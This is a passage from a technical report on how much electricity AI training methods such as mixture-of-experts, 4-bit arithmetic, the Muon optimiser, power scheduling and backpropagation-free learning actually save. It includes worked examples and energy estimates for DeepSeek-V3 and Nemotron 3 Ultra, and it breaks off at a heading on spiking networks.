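Suppose a training step uses 100 joules, of which 50 go to arithmetic, 30 to moving data and 20 to overhead. A method that halves the FLOP and changes nothing else saves 25 joules.

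Chips also lose time communicating with each other. Zoubeirou a Mayaki fitted a curve to measurements of how training speed increases with the number of chips. On that curve, each chip does 94% as much work as it would alone when 8 chips train together, and only about half as much when 64 do. Chips still draw power while they wait, so each useful FLOP takes more energy. These percentages do not apply to the largest clusters, which have faster networks and can overlap communication with arithmetic. The study's energy measurements cover only small BERT models.

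A new algorithm can also have lower chip utilisation than the one it replaces. The 10^26 FLOP training run in the earlier example used 111 GWh at 35% utilisation. With the same power per chip, a method that needed a third of the FLOP would use 37 GWh if utilisation stayed at 35%, but 65 GWh if it fell to 20%. In the second case, a 67% saving in FLOP would become a 42% saving in energy.

Developers can also save energy without reducing the number of FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues mention Flash Attention, which reduces memory traffic but leaves the amount of arithmetic unchanged. Hardware can also improve in ways that FLOP per second doesn't capture. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity in FLOP per second grew only 2.6-fold. The measure for agents also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

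In some settings, FLOP are still a good guide. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes nearly all of the reduction in time among the records for training a small model on eight H100s to fewer FLOP, and only about 1.1-fold to all other improvements together. Since the hardware stayed the same, energy probably fell roughly in line with time. But the competitors began with highly optimised software, and eight chips fit in a single server, so they avoided the communication problems of a large cluster.

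Over a longer period, the other savings may have been larger. The same article estimates that training the largest GPT-2 model cost $43,000–50,000 in 2019, while Karpathy's 2024 reproduction cost $672. Computation had become about ten times cheaper, and the reproduction used about a third of the FLOP. The remaining 2.1- to 2.5-fold reduction in cost perhaps came from higher utilisation, though some of the inputs to this calculation could be wrong by a factor of four.

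### Does scaling require repeated efficiency doublings?

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) argues that AI scaling can continue only if the computation developers get from each joule keeps doubling. The argument starts with the diminishing returns in scaling laws. A model's excess loss is the part of its loss that more computation could still remove. In Lu's example, excess loss is proportional to compute^−0.063, so reducing it by 10% takes 5.3 times as much computation, and halving it takes about 60,000 times as much.

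Lu distinguishes this "logical compute", the work that a plain version of the model would require, from the operations that chips actually perform. Better chips, less precise numbers, sparse models and higher utilisation all raise the amount of logical compute per joule, which is Lu's measure of efficiency. If the energy available each year is constant and efficiency doubles β times a year, Lu's formula for total compute after t years is:

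**compute = C₀ × (1 + (2^(βt) − 1) ÷ (β × ln 2))**

C₀ is the computation that one year's energy provides at the starting level of efficiency.

The assumption of constant energy does not fit the past. At the growth rates given earlier, 4.2-fold a year for training compute and 1.4-fold for hardware energy efficiency, the energy used per run has grown about threefold a year. Of roughly two doublings in compute each year, about half a doubling came from better hardware and one and a half from more electricity. Efficiency would account for a larger share under Lu's broader definition, but much of the growth clearly came from using more energy. If the energy supply stops growing, efficiency becomes the only source of growth in computation.

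Lu's formula also adds up all the computation since the starting date, as if developers used it to train a single model. With no efficiency gains, it gives six times the initial compute after five years, enough to reduce excess loss by 11%. If efficiency doubles every two years, it gives 14 times the initial compute and a 15% reduction, so the doublings make only a modest difference over that period.

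Developers start new runs instead of extending one for years. Suppose the energy for each one-year run stays constant. Without efficiency gains, a run starting five years from now would have the same compute as one starting today. If efficiency doubled every two years, it would have 5.7 times as much. So if energy is fixed, treating each run separately supports Lu's conclusion better than the published formula does.

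Lu illustrates possible values of β with two historical trends. The training compute needed for a certain level of image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, which gives 0.75 doublings a year. The price of inference at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell 280-fold in two years, which gives 4.1 doublings a year. Lu acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable. Neither trend measures logical FLOP per joule, because the first tracks the computation needed for a task and the second tracks a price. Computation per joule on leading AI chips improves by 40% a year, which gives about 0.5 doublings a year, the same as Lu's baseline.

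## Training methods that save energy on current chips

Developers can get more training from each joule on current chips. They can activate only part of a model for each token, use lower-precision numbers, update parameters more effectively, choose better data, or waste less power while chips wait for each other. Most studies of these methods measure savings in FLOP, tokens or hours, and the electricity saving is often smaller.

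### Mixture-of-experts models

In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token uses every parameter. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the largest part of most layers with many smaller networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and the layer combines their outputs. Only the parameters that a token uses, called active parameters, add to the training compute.

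Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models to predict how much computation this saves, then tested the prediction on a matched pair of models. The dense model had 6.1 billion parameters. The MoE model had 17.5 billion but activated only 0.85 billion per token, because the router chose 12 of 384 experts in each MoE layer and one more expert was always active. Both models trained on the same trillion tokens, and their final losses differed by less than 0.01. Training the MoE model took about a seventh of the FLOP, and its average benchmark score was slightly higher, at 45.5 against 44.0. On one set of hard reasoning tasks, however, it scored 35.7 against the dense model's 48.0.

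Tian and colleagues found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with training compute and with the share of experts left inactive. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the advantage at only about twofold, so its size depends heavily on the model's design and on what it is compared with.

The saving in chip time is smaller than the saving in FLOP. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the same number of active parameters but different numbers of experts. Models with 4, 16 and 32 experts took 1.17, 1.44 and 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as dense models. Utilisation fell from 35.7% in the dense models to 22.0% with 32 experts. The researchers had not tuned their code for each design, so a large developer would probably see a smaller penalty. If the 1.69-fold penalty applied to the matched pair above, a sevenfold saving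 in FLOP would become a fourfold saving in GPU-hours.

Measurements of electricity use during inference show a similar gap. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) compared Qwen 3 models on Nvidia's B200 chips. An MoE model with 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters active did about a tenth of the arithmetic of a dense model with 32 billion parameters, but used only 3.56 times less energy per token. A larger MoE model, with 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters active, used more energy than the dense model because its parameters had to be spread over more chips.

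On small devices, an MoE model can use more energy per token than a dense model with a similar number of active parameters. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) found that an MoE model that activates 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters used 2.1 times as much energy per token as a dense model with 1 billion parameters. The device spent much of its time fetching experts from memory. This is less of a problem in training, where batches are large enough that each expert fetched can process many tokens.

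MoE models have other drawbacks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, points out that every expert must stay in memory even if few are active. The router can also collapse, sending most tokens to the same few experts, and GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, must be modified to work properly with these models.

Developers of leading open models have accepted these drawbacks. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), and NVIDIA's largest open model activates 55 billion of 550 billion (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the designs of their leading models.

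### Lower-precision arithmetic

Chips multiply numbers faster and move less data when each number is stored in fewer bits. For years, developers trained language models mainly in BF16, a 16-bit format, but many have since moved to 8 bits. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also support 4-bit arithmetic, which has a peak speed four times that of BF16 on the GB200 and six times on the newer GB300.

NVIDIA's NVFP4 format stores each number in four bits, which can represent only 15 values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the negatives of the last seven. To cover a wider range, it groups numbers into blocks of 16 and stores an 8-bit scale factor for each block, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. If the largest number in a block is 12, the software divides the whole block by 2, so the 12 becomes 6, the largest value available. A 5.2 in the same block becomes 2.6, which rounds to 3 and becomes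 6 when multiplied by 2 again.

Such errors can derail training if they build up over many steps. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), by NVIDIA, combines four measures against them:

- **Sensitive layers stay in higher precision.** These make up about 15% of the network, mostly near its end.
- **Random Hadamard transforms spread out extreme values.** One very large number forces a coarse scale on its whole block. In a small example, the transform turns 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4. The software transforms both inputs of a multiplication in matching ways, so apart from rounding the result stays the same.
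- **Gradients round at random.** A value of 2.6 becomes 3 with a probability of 60% and 2 with a probability of 40%, so it is right on average. Ordinary rounding would give 3 every time, and the bias could accumulate.
- **Weights share scale factors in 16 × 16 squares.** The forward and backward passes then work with the same rounded weights.

NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in this way and compared it with the same model trained mostly in 8 bits. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly over 1.5% higher at the end. It scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge (62.58% against 62.62%), but averaged lower on coding tasks (56.7% against 59.5%). Removing any one of the four measures partway through training made the loss worse.

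In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined this recipe with later ideas and compared the result with BF16. After a trillion tokens, the loss gap was under 1.2% for a dense model with 8 billion parameters and under 0.81% for an MoE model with 30 billion. Without the high-precision layers, training of the dense model broke down after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the recipes also kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, so developers cannot rely on short experiments to find the best one.

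High-precision layers may not always be necessary. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports training a model with 4 billion parameters on about 4.5 trillion tokens, using 4-bit arithmetic even in the first and last layers.

Even a 1% gap in loss can matter. On the scaling curve in Lu's example, a model with 1% more excess loss is about as good as one trained with 15% less compute. One per cent of the total loss is more than 1% of the excess loss, so the equivalent reduction in compute could be larger. Developers can close much of the gap by switching to higher precision near the end of training.

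The gap seems to be smaller in the largest run. NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens. At 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, engineers copied the model and continued training the copy in BF16 for comparison. The average gap was below 0.4%. On Lu's curve, an excess loss 0.4% higher corresponds to about 6% of compute.

Training speeds up by far less than the fourfold increase in peak speed, because 4-bit arithmetic leaves much of the work unchanged, including attention and the optimiser. *Quartet II* (2026) reports that models with 3.3 to 11 billion parameters trained 1.48 to 1.68 times as fast as in BF16 on B200 chips, with the largest gain for the largest model. The gain for *Dory1.0-4B* was only about 20%. The last 1.5 trillion of its 6 trillion training tokens were also scheduled for BF16, so 4-bit arithmetic shortened the whole run by only about 13%.

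Speed and accuracy can also conflict. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), the fastest NVFP4 version processed 32,500 tokens per second on each GPU and ended with a loss 2.69% above BF16's. Two slower versions processed about 27,000 tokens per second and ended with losses 0.87% and 1.34% above BF16's.

These figures measure training time, not energy. If a chip draws the same power in either format, training 1.2 to 1.68 times as fast cuts its energy use by 17–40%, before accounting for the higher loss.

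NVIDIA also used NVFP4 for the model described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), so the method has moved beyond small experiments. DeepSeek-V4, by contrast, stores its experts in 4 bits but multiplies them by 8-bit numbers. This saves memory, but on current chips it runs no faster than using 8 bits for both.

### Better optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's parameters. The usual choice, AdamW, treats each parameter separately. It keeps running averages of the parameter's gradient and of the gradient's square, and uses them to set the size of each change.

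Muon, a newer optimiser, updates each matrix of parameters as a whole. A typical gradient matrix has a few strong directions and many weak ones, so an ordinary update mostly follows the strong ones. Muon makes all directions about equally strong. If the gradient's strengths in two directions are 10 and 0.1, both become roughly 1. Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths, and replaces it with an approximation of UVᵀ. AdamW usually still handles the parameters that Muon does not suit, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers.

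Muon finds the approximation by repeating a calculation with three matrix multiplications, usually five times. For a square matrix of width d, this takes about 30d³ FLOP per update. Training the same matrix on a batch of B tokens takes 6d²B FLOP, so Muon increases the compute by a fraction of 5d/B. That is 0.65% for a width of 8,192 and a batch of 6.3 million tokens, but 47% for a width of 384 and a batch of 4,096 tokens.

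This difference helps explain why small experiments can make Muon look bad. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained tiny models on a single chip, trying 23 settings for each optimiser and doing five final runs per model. Muon always ended with a lower loss when both optimisers were given the same data. When they were given the same time instead, AdamW was 3–7% better on language by the study's measure of average loss, because Muon's updates took more than half of the training time. The researchers warn against applying this result to larger models or faster software.

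Researchers dispute how much Muon helps at larger sizes. Its developers and others have claimed that it trains twice as fast as AdamW, and there are similar claims for several rival optimisers. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many of these comparisons used a poorly tuned AdamW. They found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe could double AdamW's speed.

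Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and for several training lengths. AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as many tokens as the best alternatives, including Muon, to reach the same loss in the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as many in the largest. The comparison counts tokens, so it leaves out any extra time the alternatives take to process them. The researchers cite overheads of under 10% for well-written software, but an overhead near that limit would cancel most of the gain in the largest models.

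A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again finds a gain of about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters for ordinary Muon, but 20–30% for a version that also keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. This version's advantage grew with the length of training. It also beat AdamW on a model with 8 billion parameters, but the researchers chose the settings for that test by hand, so it does not meet the earlier study's standard of fair tuning.

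Developers of large models have adopted Muon despite the dispute. DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4 and reports faster and more stable training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a variant that treats parts of the attention mechanism separately, and notes that the developers of GLM 5 and Kimi K3 also found this variant better. Adoption by several competing companies suggests a real benefit, but Muon seems more likely to cut the tokens needed by 10–30% than by half.

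### Better data and distillation

Developers can also save computation by training on text from which a model learns more per token. They use software to remove duplicates and low-quality pages, use other models to rewrite or generate text, and decide which text to train on at each stage. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 15 trillion tokens chosen mainly for variety, then on 5 trillion chosen mainly for quality.

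NVIDIA tested some of its new data sets on a smaller model that had already trained on 14.9 trillion tokens. After another 100 billion tokens that included new legal texts and exercises, the model's average on a set of legal tasks rose from 64.6 to 74.7. In a separate test, a mixture of artificial questions and answers raised a model's score on difficult science questions from 30.8 to 41.9, while its mathematics average barely changed. Well-chosen data can therefore improve particular skills with little extra training, but these tests did not measure how much less energy a generally capable model would need.

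Artificial data also takes energy to produce. NVIDIA generated some of its legal data with a Qwen model that has 22 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, each token the model writes takes 4.4 × 10^10 FLOP. Training Nemotron 3 Ultra on that token takes 3.3 × 10^11 FLOP, so writing it adds about 13% to the training computation. If the model being trained has only 3 billion active parameters, writing the token takes 2.4 times as much computation as training on it. The developer can reduce the added computation per model by training several models on the same text.

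In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then combined their skills in one student model. The student writes an answer, a teacher calculates the probability it would have given each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. NVIDIA used a similar method for Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten specialist teachers.

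This process needs more computation per token than ordinary training. If the teacher and student are the same size, the student uses 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate each token, the teacher uses 2 to score it, and training the student on it uses 6, for a total of 10 compared with 6 in ordinary training. Distillation saves energy only if the student needs far fewer tokens, or if the finished student uses little enough energy to run that it offsets the extra training energy.

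Whether to count the energy used to train the teacher depends on why the developer trained it. Suppose a teacher takes 100 GWh to train, and each student then takes 10 GWh instead of 30. If the developer trained the teacher only for this purpose, it must train five students to recover that energy. If it would have trained the teacher anyway to sell access to it, the first student saves 20 GWh. Controlled comparisons that measure the electricity used to train both teacher and student are hard to find, so the real saving is less certain than for the other methods.

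### Scheduling and power management

Large training runs waste energy when chips wait for each other. Developers often divide a model's layers into stages on different chips, and some stages take longer than others. A chip that finishes early still draws power while it waits.

Slowing that chip down can save energy without delaying the run. A chip needs a higher voltage to run faster, so its power rises more steeply than its speed. Suppose two chips each draw 700 watts at full speed, including a fixed 200 watts that they also draw while waiting. One needs 100 milliseconds for its stage and the other needs 80. At full speed, the second chip uses 60 joules, 56 while working and 4 while waiting. At 80% speed, it finishes in 100 milliseconds, at the same time as the first. Assuming that the variable 500 watts falls with the cube of speed, the second chip then draws 456 watts and uses 45.6 joules,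 a saving of 24%. The first chip still uses 70 joules, so the saving for the pair is 11%.

Perseus, a training system that researchers at the University of Michigan and elsewhere presented in 2024, finds such opportunities automatically. It measures how a chip's speed affects the time and energy each piece of work takes, then slows every piece that can run slower without delaying the whole. The researchers reported energy savings of up to 30% without slowing training. The savings are smaller when the developer has divided the work more evenly.

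Better scheduling can also shorten the wait. It is especially useful for MoE models, because their chips constantly send tokens to experts on other chips. *FlowMoE* (2025) describes software that schedules much of this communication while the chips are computing. The software used 10–16% less energy than the best of four alternatives and 33–41% less than the simplest. These measurements cover whole GPU cards but not the rest of the server or the cooling. DeepSeek also overlaps communication and computation in training DeepSeek-V4, so at least one leading developer uses this kind of scheduling. It is less clear whether any leading developer uses Perseus.

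A simpler measure is a power cap, which limits how much power each chip may draw. Unlike Perseus, it usually slows the whole run. Capping the example chip at 456 watts would make the run 25% longer but reduce the chip's energy use by 19%. Other equipment in the data centre would also have to run for longer, and if it draws a constant 400 watts per chip, the total saving shrinks to about 3%.

The same cap reduces power by 22%, from 1,100 to 856 watts per chip. A developer with a fixed power supply could run 29% more chips, each at 80% speed, but would gain only about 3% in total computation. That would rarely justify buying the extra chips. Caps are more useful for short periods, such as when a grid is under strain.

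### DeepSeek-V3 and a newer model in megawatt-hours

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, combines several of these methods. It is an MoE model with 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters active, and DeepSeek trained it largely with 8-bit arithmetic. The company reported that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of those hours.

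DeepSeek did not report electricity, but the measurements by Newkirk and colleagues imply that an H100 accounts for 1.3 to 1.5 kW at facility level. If the H800 is similar:

- 2.788 million hours × 1.3 kW is about 3,600 MWh.
- 2.788 million hours × 1.5 kW is about 4,200 MWh.
- All 2,048 chips together draw about 2.7 to 3.1 MW, and the reported hours amount to 57 days.

The midpoint, 3,900 MWh, is roughly what 370 American homes use in a year and about 1/80 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Most of the difference comes from the amount of computation. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 5 × 10^26 for all of Grok 4's training.

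The figure omits DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs, which the company left out of its count. It also omits the energy used to train the reasoning model that DeepSeek-V3 learned from in post-training, to make the chips, and to run the finished model. At the companies Denain and Wu studied, final training runs accounted for 10–23% of spending. If DeepSeek-V3's final run accounted for the same share of the energy used to develop it, the total would be about 17 to 39 GWh.

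Nemotron 3 Ultra offers a 2026 comparison, but it requires more assumptions. Its 55 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens imply 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, twice as much as DeepSeek-V3. NVFP4 requires Blackwell chips. In Reflection AI's Beam run, each Blackwell-class chip delivered about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second at 18% utilisation. A 20% gain from 4-bit arithmetic would raise that to about 5 × 10^14, and also increasing utilisation to 35% would raise it to almost 10^15. Epoch AI's example of a 10 GW run allows 2.7 kW per chip, including all overhead.

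| | DeepSeek-V3 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2026 |
| Pretraining compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GPU-hours for pretraining | 2.66 million, reported | 1.8–3.7 million, estimated |
| Facility power per chip | 1.3–1.5 kW | 2.7 kW |
| Pretraining energy | 3,500–4,000 MWh | 5,000–10,000 MWh |

The range for Nemotron 3 Ultra is too wide to show whether NVIDIA got more computation from each joule than DeepSeek did. It is probably too high, because 2.7 kW is a planning figure for peak load. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the specialist teachers and the artificial data, which matter more for Nemotron 3 Ultra than they did for DeepSeek-V3.

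### Studies that measure electricity directly

Experiments that measure the electricity used in training are much smaller than these runs. For *Revisiting Training Scale*, Dwyer (2026) trained a language model with 1.1 billion parameters 150 times on a single GPU and recorded the GPU's power once a minute. Each run made three passes over 500,000, 1 million or 2 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used about 2.5 million times as many tokens as the longest of Dwyer's runs, counting all three passes.

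Dwyer concludes that training became less efficient as the number of tokens grew. But the study measures efficiency by dividing the model's performance by the number of tokens, so doubling the tokens halves the score unless performance improves greatly. These runs started with an already trained model that had little room to improve. The GPU's average power also rose with the number of tokens. This may be partly due to how power was measured, because software took one reading at the start of each run, before the GPU was fully busy, and that reading lowers the average more in a short run.

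Zoubeirou a Mayaki measured the energy use of many versions of BERT with different depths and widths. However, the study predicts the effect of using more GPUs from training time rather than metered electricity. That works only if average power stays roughly constant as GPUs are added, which may not be true in clusters of thousands of GPUs.

Measuring energy directly is valuable even on this scale because the result can contradict a count of operations. Pina and De Silva (2026), in *Direct GPU Energy Measurements of Batch-Level Sharing*, changed an MoE model's router so that tokens processed together would share more experts. The GPU read 25–31% fewer expert weights, but energy per token fell by only 12–18%. In a separate test with small networks that control simulated agents, a network with most of its units switched off used 11 times as much energy as a small dense network that could do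 the same job, even though switching off units should have saved energy. Both results come from a single type of GPU, and the MoE test covers only the forward pass.

### Why the savings do not multiply

Combining training methods usually saves less energy than their separate savings suggest, because each method affects only part of the energy. For example, if one method halves the energy of training and another saves a third, the two together usually save less than two-thirds.

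In the earlier example, a training step uses 100 joules, with 50 for arithmetic, 30 for moving data and 20 for overhead. An MoE design halves the arithmetic but raises data movement to 40 joules, for a total of 85. Lower precision halves the energy per operation and, for simplicity, is assumed to change nothing else, so used alone it brings the total to 75. With both methods, the step uses 72.5 joules (12.5 for arithmetic, 40 for data movement and 20 for overhead), which is more than the roughly 64 predicted by multiplying 0.85 by 0.75. Once a developer uses lower precision, adding the MoE design saves only 2.5 joules.

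Real 4-bit formats also reduce data movement, so the actual result could be better. But improving one part of a system can expose a bottleneck in another, as *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (Dwyer, 2026), a review of efficient training, notes. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) states that moving data now takes more energy than computing with it. The paper is a research agenda without experiments of its own, but if this is right, the energy used to move data will soon limit the savings from methods that reduce only arithmetic.

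Some methods save less when combined because they remove the same waste. Perseus saves energy by slowing chips that would otherwise wait, so it saves less once better scheduling has shortened the wait. Other combinations increase a method's overhead. Muon's extra computation is small because each update covers millions of tokens, but in Nemotron 3 Ultra, each token goes to 22 of 512 experts in a layer. An average expert therefore receives only about 4% of the tokens, which would raise an overhead of 0.65% for a given matrix to 15%. Smaller experts reduce this overhead but do not eliminate it.

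Even parts of one method can interact unpredictably. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, adding a Hadamard transform to one 4-bit recipe cut its excess loss over BF16 from 6.53% to 2.11% and hardly slowed training, but adding a transform to another recipe made it slower and less accurate.

Methods can also work better together. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) finds that random rounding alone can destabilise training, but works well after a Hadamard transform has evened out the gradients. Scale matters too, since MoE designs save a larger share of FLOP in larger runs, and 4-bit arithmetic speeds up large models more than small ones. Multiplying the separate savings could therefore underestimate the combined saving as well as overestimate it, and only a test of the complete combination at close to full size would give a reliable figure.

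## Alternatives to backpropagation and digital chips

The savings described so far come from better ways of using digital chips to run backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each parameter should change. Some researchers and companies want to replace backpropagation, digital chips or both. They advertise much larger savings, from 100-fold to 10-million-fold, but the largest figures are mostly predictions about running finished models, not measurements of training.

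### What backpropagation costs

In the forward pass, each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters called weights and sends the results, called activations, to the next layer. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error in the final prediction.

The backward pass takes about four of the six FLOP per parameter per token. Two carry the error back, and two combine it with the activations to calculate the weight changes. A method that trained every layer on every token without passing errors between layers could skip only the first two, so it would save at most a third of the total.

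Chips also have to store each layer's activations until the backward pass reaches that layer, then fetch them again. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) found that activations took up 95% of the memory in use while training a model with about 400 million parameters. Developers can delete activations and recalculate them during the backward pass, but repeating the forward pass adds a third to the arithmetic. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recalculating all activations cut training speed by a quarter, as expected from the extra arithmetic.

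Waiting for the error wastes energy too. Suppose a model's layers sit on p chips in a row, and each training step sends M small batches through them. With a standard schedule, the chips are idle for this share of the time:

**idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (M + p − 1)**

With eight chips and 24 batches, the idle share is 23%. With 72 batches, it falls to 9%.

### The 2025 comparison of backpropagation-free methods

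Local-learning rules give each layer or group of layers its own target, so no error signal has to travel through the whole network. *Beyond Backpropagation* (Spyra, 2025) compared three such methods with backpropagation and measured the GPU's energy use directly.

- **Forward-Forward**, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. One pass uses an image with its correct label written into the first pixels, and the other uses a wrong label. Each layer learns to produce large activations for correct labels and small ones for wrong labels. To classify a new image, the software tries every label and picks the one with the strongest response.
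- **Cascaded-Forward** attaches a separate classifier to each block of layers. The blocks either keep random weights or first learn from the final error, which reaches them through fixed random matrices.
- **Mono-Forward** gives each layer a small extra matrix that turns its activations into a score for each class. The layer and its matrix learn to give the correct class the highest score, then training moves on to the next layer.

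Spyra compared each method with backpropagation on the same network, tuned the settings of both, and averaged three runs on Nvidia A100 GPUs. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains the same number of clothing images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 small colour photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. In the table, "3 × 1,000" means three hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and the second figure in each pair is for backpropagation.

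| Method | Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-Forward | MNIST | 3 × 1,000 | 98.3% / 98.1% | 6.68 / 1.52 |
| Forward-Forward | MNIST | 4 × 2,000 | 98.4% / 98.4% | 14.26 / 4.23 |
| Forward-Forward | Fashion-MNIST | 4 × 2,000 | 89.6% / 88.9% | 14.28 / 1.48 |
| Cascaded-Forward, random blocks | CIFAR-10 | 3 convolutional blocks | 66.1% / 79.3% | 5.50 / 6.81 |
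| Cascaded-Forward, trained blocks | CIFAR-10 | 3 convolutional blocks | 77.6% / 79.3% | 27.37 / 6.81 |
| Mono-Forward | MNIST | 2 × 1,000 | 98.1% / 98.1% | 0.60 / 0.69 |
| Mono-Forward | Fashion-MNIST | 2 × 1,000 | 89.7% / 89.2% | 0.86 / 0.79 |
| Mono-Forward | CIFAR-10 | 3 × 2,000 | 62.3% / 61.1% | 3.17 / 5.35 |
| Mono-Forward | CIFAR-100 | 3 × 2,000 | 30.3% / 29.9% | 2.02 / 2.30 |

The Forward-Forward algorithm matched backpropagation's accuracy but used 3 to 10 times as much energy. On Fashion-MNIST it needed about 90 passes through the data, compared with 16 for backpropagation, and its many small operations often left the GPU idle.

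Mono-Forward did much better, using 41% less energy than backpropagation on CIFAR-10. It used 10% more on Fashion-MNIST, but that difference is within the variation between runs. The GPU was only 9–11% busy with Mono-Forward and 16–17% busy with backpropagation. Mono-Forward trains one layer at a time, so on CIFAR-10 it did only about a quarter as much arithmetic as backpropagation, by a rough count that assumes equal time on each layer, yet it used 59% as much energy. A large developer keeps its chips much busier, so these results are not a good guide to how much energy it would save.

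The choice of network also affected accuracy more than the learning rule did. Backpropagation reached 79% on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, while Mono-Forward reached 62% with a plain network. The plain networks have only 2 to 14 million parameters, and Spyra warns that Mono-Forward's results may not carry over to transformers.

### Local learning in language models

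Moon and colleagues tested local learning on language models with about 125 and 400 million parameters. They split each model into two or four blocks and used backpropagation within each block but not between blocks. They gave each block its own output layer to predict the next token, and discarded all but the last of these layers after training.

The best four-block version of the larger model ended with a loss 2.6% higher than backpropagation's, and its extra output layers added 48% to the training FLOP. On the scaling curve in Lu's example, a 2.6% higher loss corresponds to training with about a third less compute. Counting the extra layers, local learning would then need about 2.2 times as many FLOP as backpropagation to produce an equally good model. The later blocks barely improved on the first block's predictions, apparently because each block learned features for its own prediction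 and few that helped the next block.

Yin and colleagues reduced this problem by giving every block a read-only copy of the final block's output layer. They trained models with up to 2 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. They believe theirs is the first local-learning method to pretrain a language model with over a billion parameters. When they split the largest model in two, its perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token) was 3% higher than with backpropagation. Its average accuracy on six tests was 45.8%, compared with 46.1% for backpropagation.

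Splitting a model in two required 11–13% more FLOP, and the largest model trained about 15% more slowly than with backpropagation. The method did better when the researchers spread a deep model, with 96 layers but only 1.2 billion parameters, over eight GPUs. Each GPU could discard its activations almost immediately, which cut peak activation memory from 17.4 to 2.5 gigabytes. This allowed larger batches, and training ran up to 1.44 times as fast as the best result with a standard pipeline schedule. If the GPUs drew the same power, the speedup would save up to 31% of the energy per token. With 24-layer models and equal batch sizes, however, the method was 9–28% slower than the standard schedule.

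Local learning may be more useful for splitting training between sites. When Yin and colleagues limited the link between two halves of a model to 1 gigabit per second, their method slowed by 1.2% and backpropagation slowed by 51%.

### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation uses physical systems that settle into a state of minimum energy, such as networks of springs or resistors. The system first settles with only the input applied. A weak force then nudges its output towards the right answer, and the system settles again. The difference between the two states shows how to change each weight.

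For example, suppose a system's output h settles where ½(h − wx)² is smallest, with a weight w of 2 and an input x of 1. It settles at 2, but the right answer is 3. A pull towards 3 with a strength of 0.1 moves it to 2.091. Dividing the shift of 0.091 by 0.1 gives 0.91, close to the exact gradient of 1 (ignoring its sign). Repeating the test with an equal push away from 3 and averaging the two results gives 1.01. A real device would settle physically, so the chip would not need to compute a separate backward pass.

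*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) describes a ten-layer network trained with equilibrium propagation on 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's top five guesses missed the correct class for 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.20% when it was trained with backpropagation. This is the largest demonstration of the method to date, but it was simulated on GPUs. Simulating the network settling takes extra computation, so the result is evidence about accuracy but not energy use. Kerjan and colleagues consider it unclear whether this type of network would run efficiently on physical hardware, and the devices that have learned this way are still very small.

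### Spiking networks on neuromorphic chips

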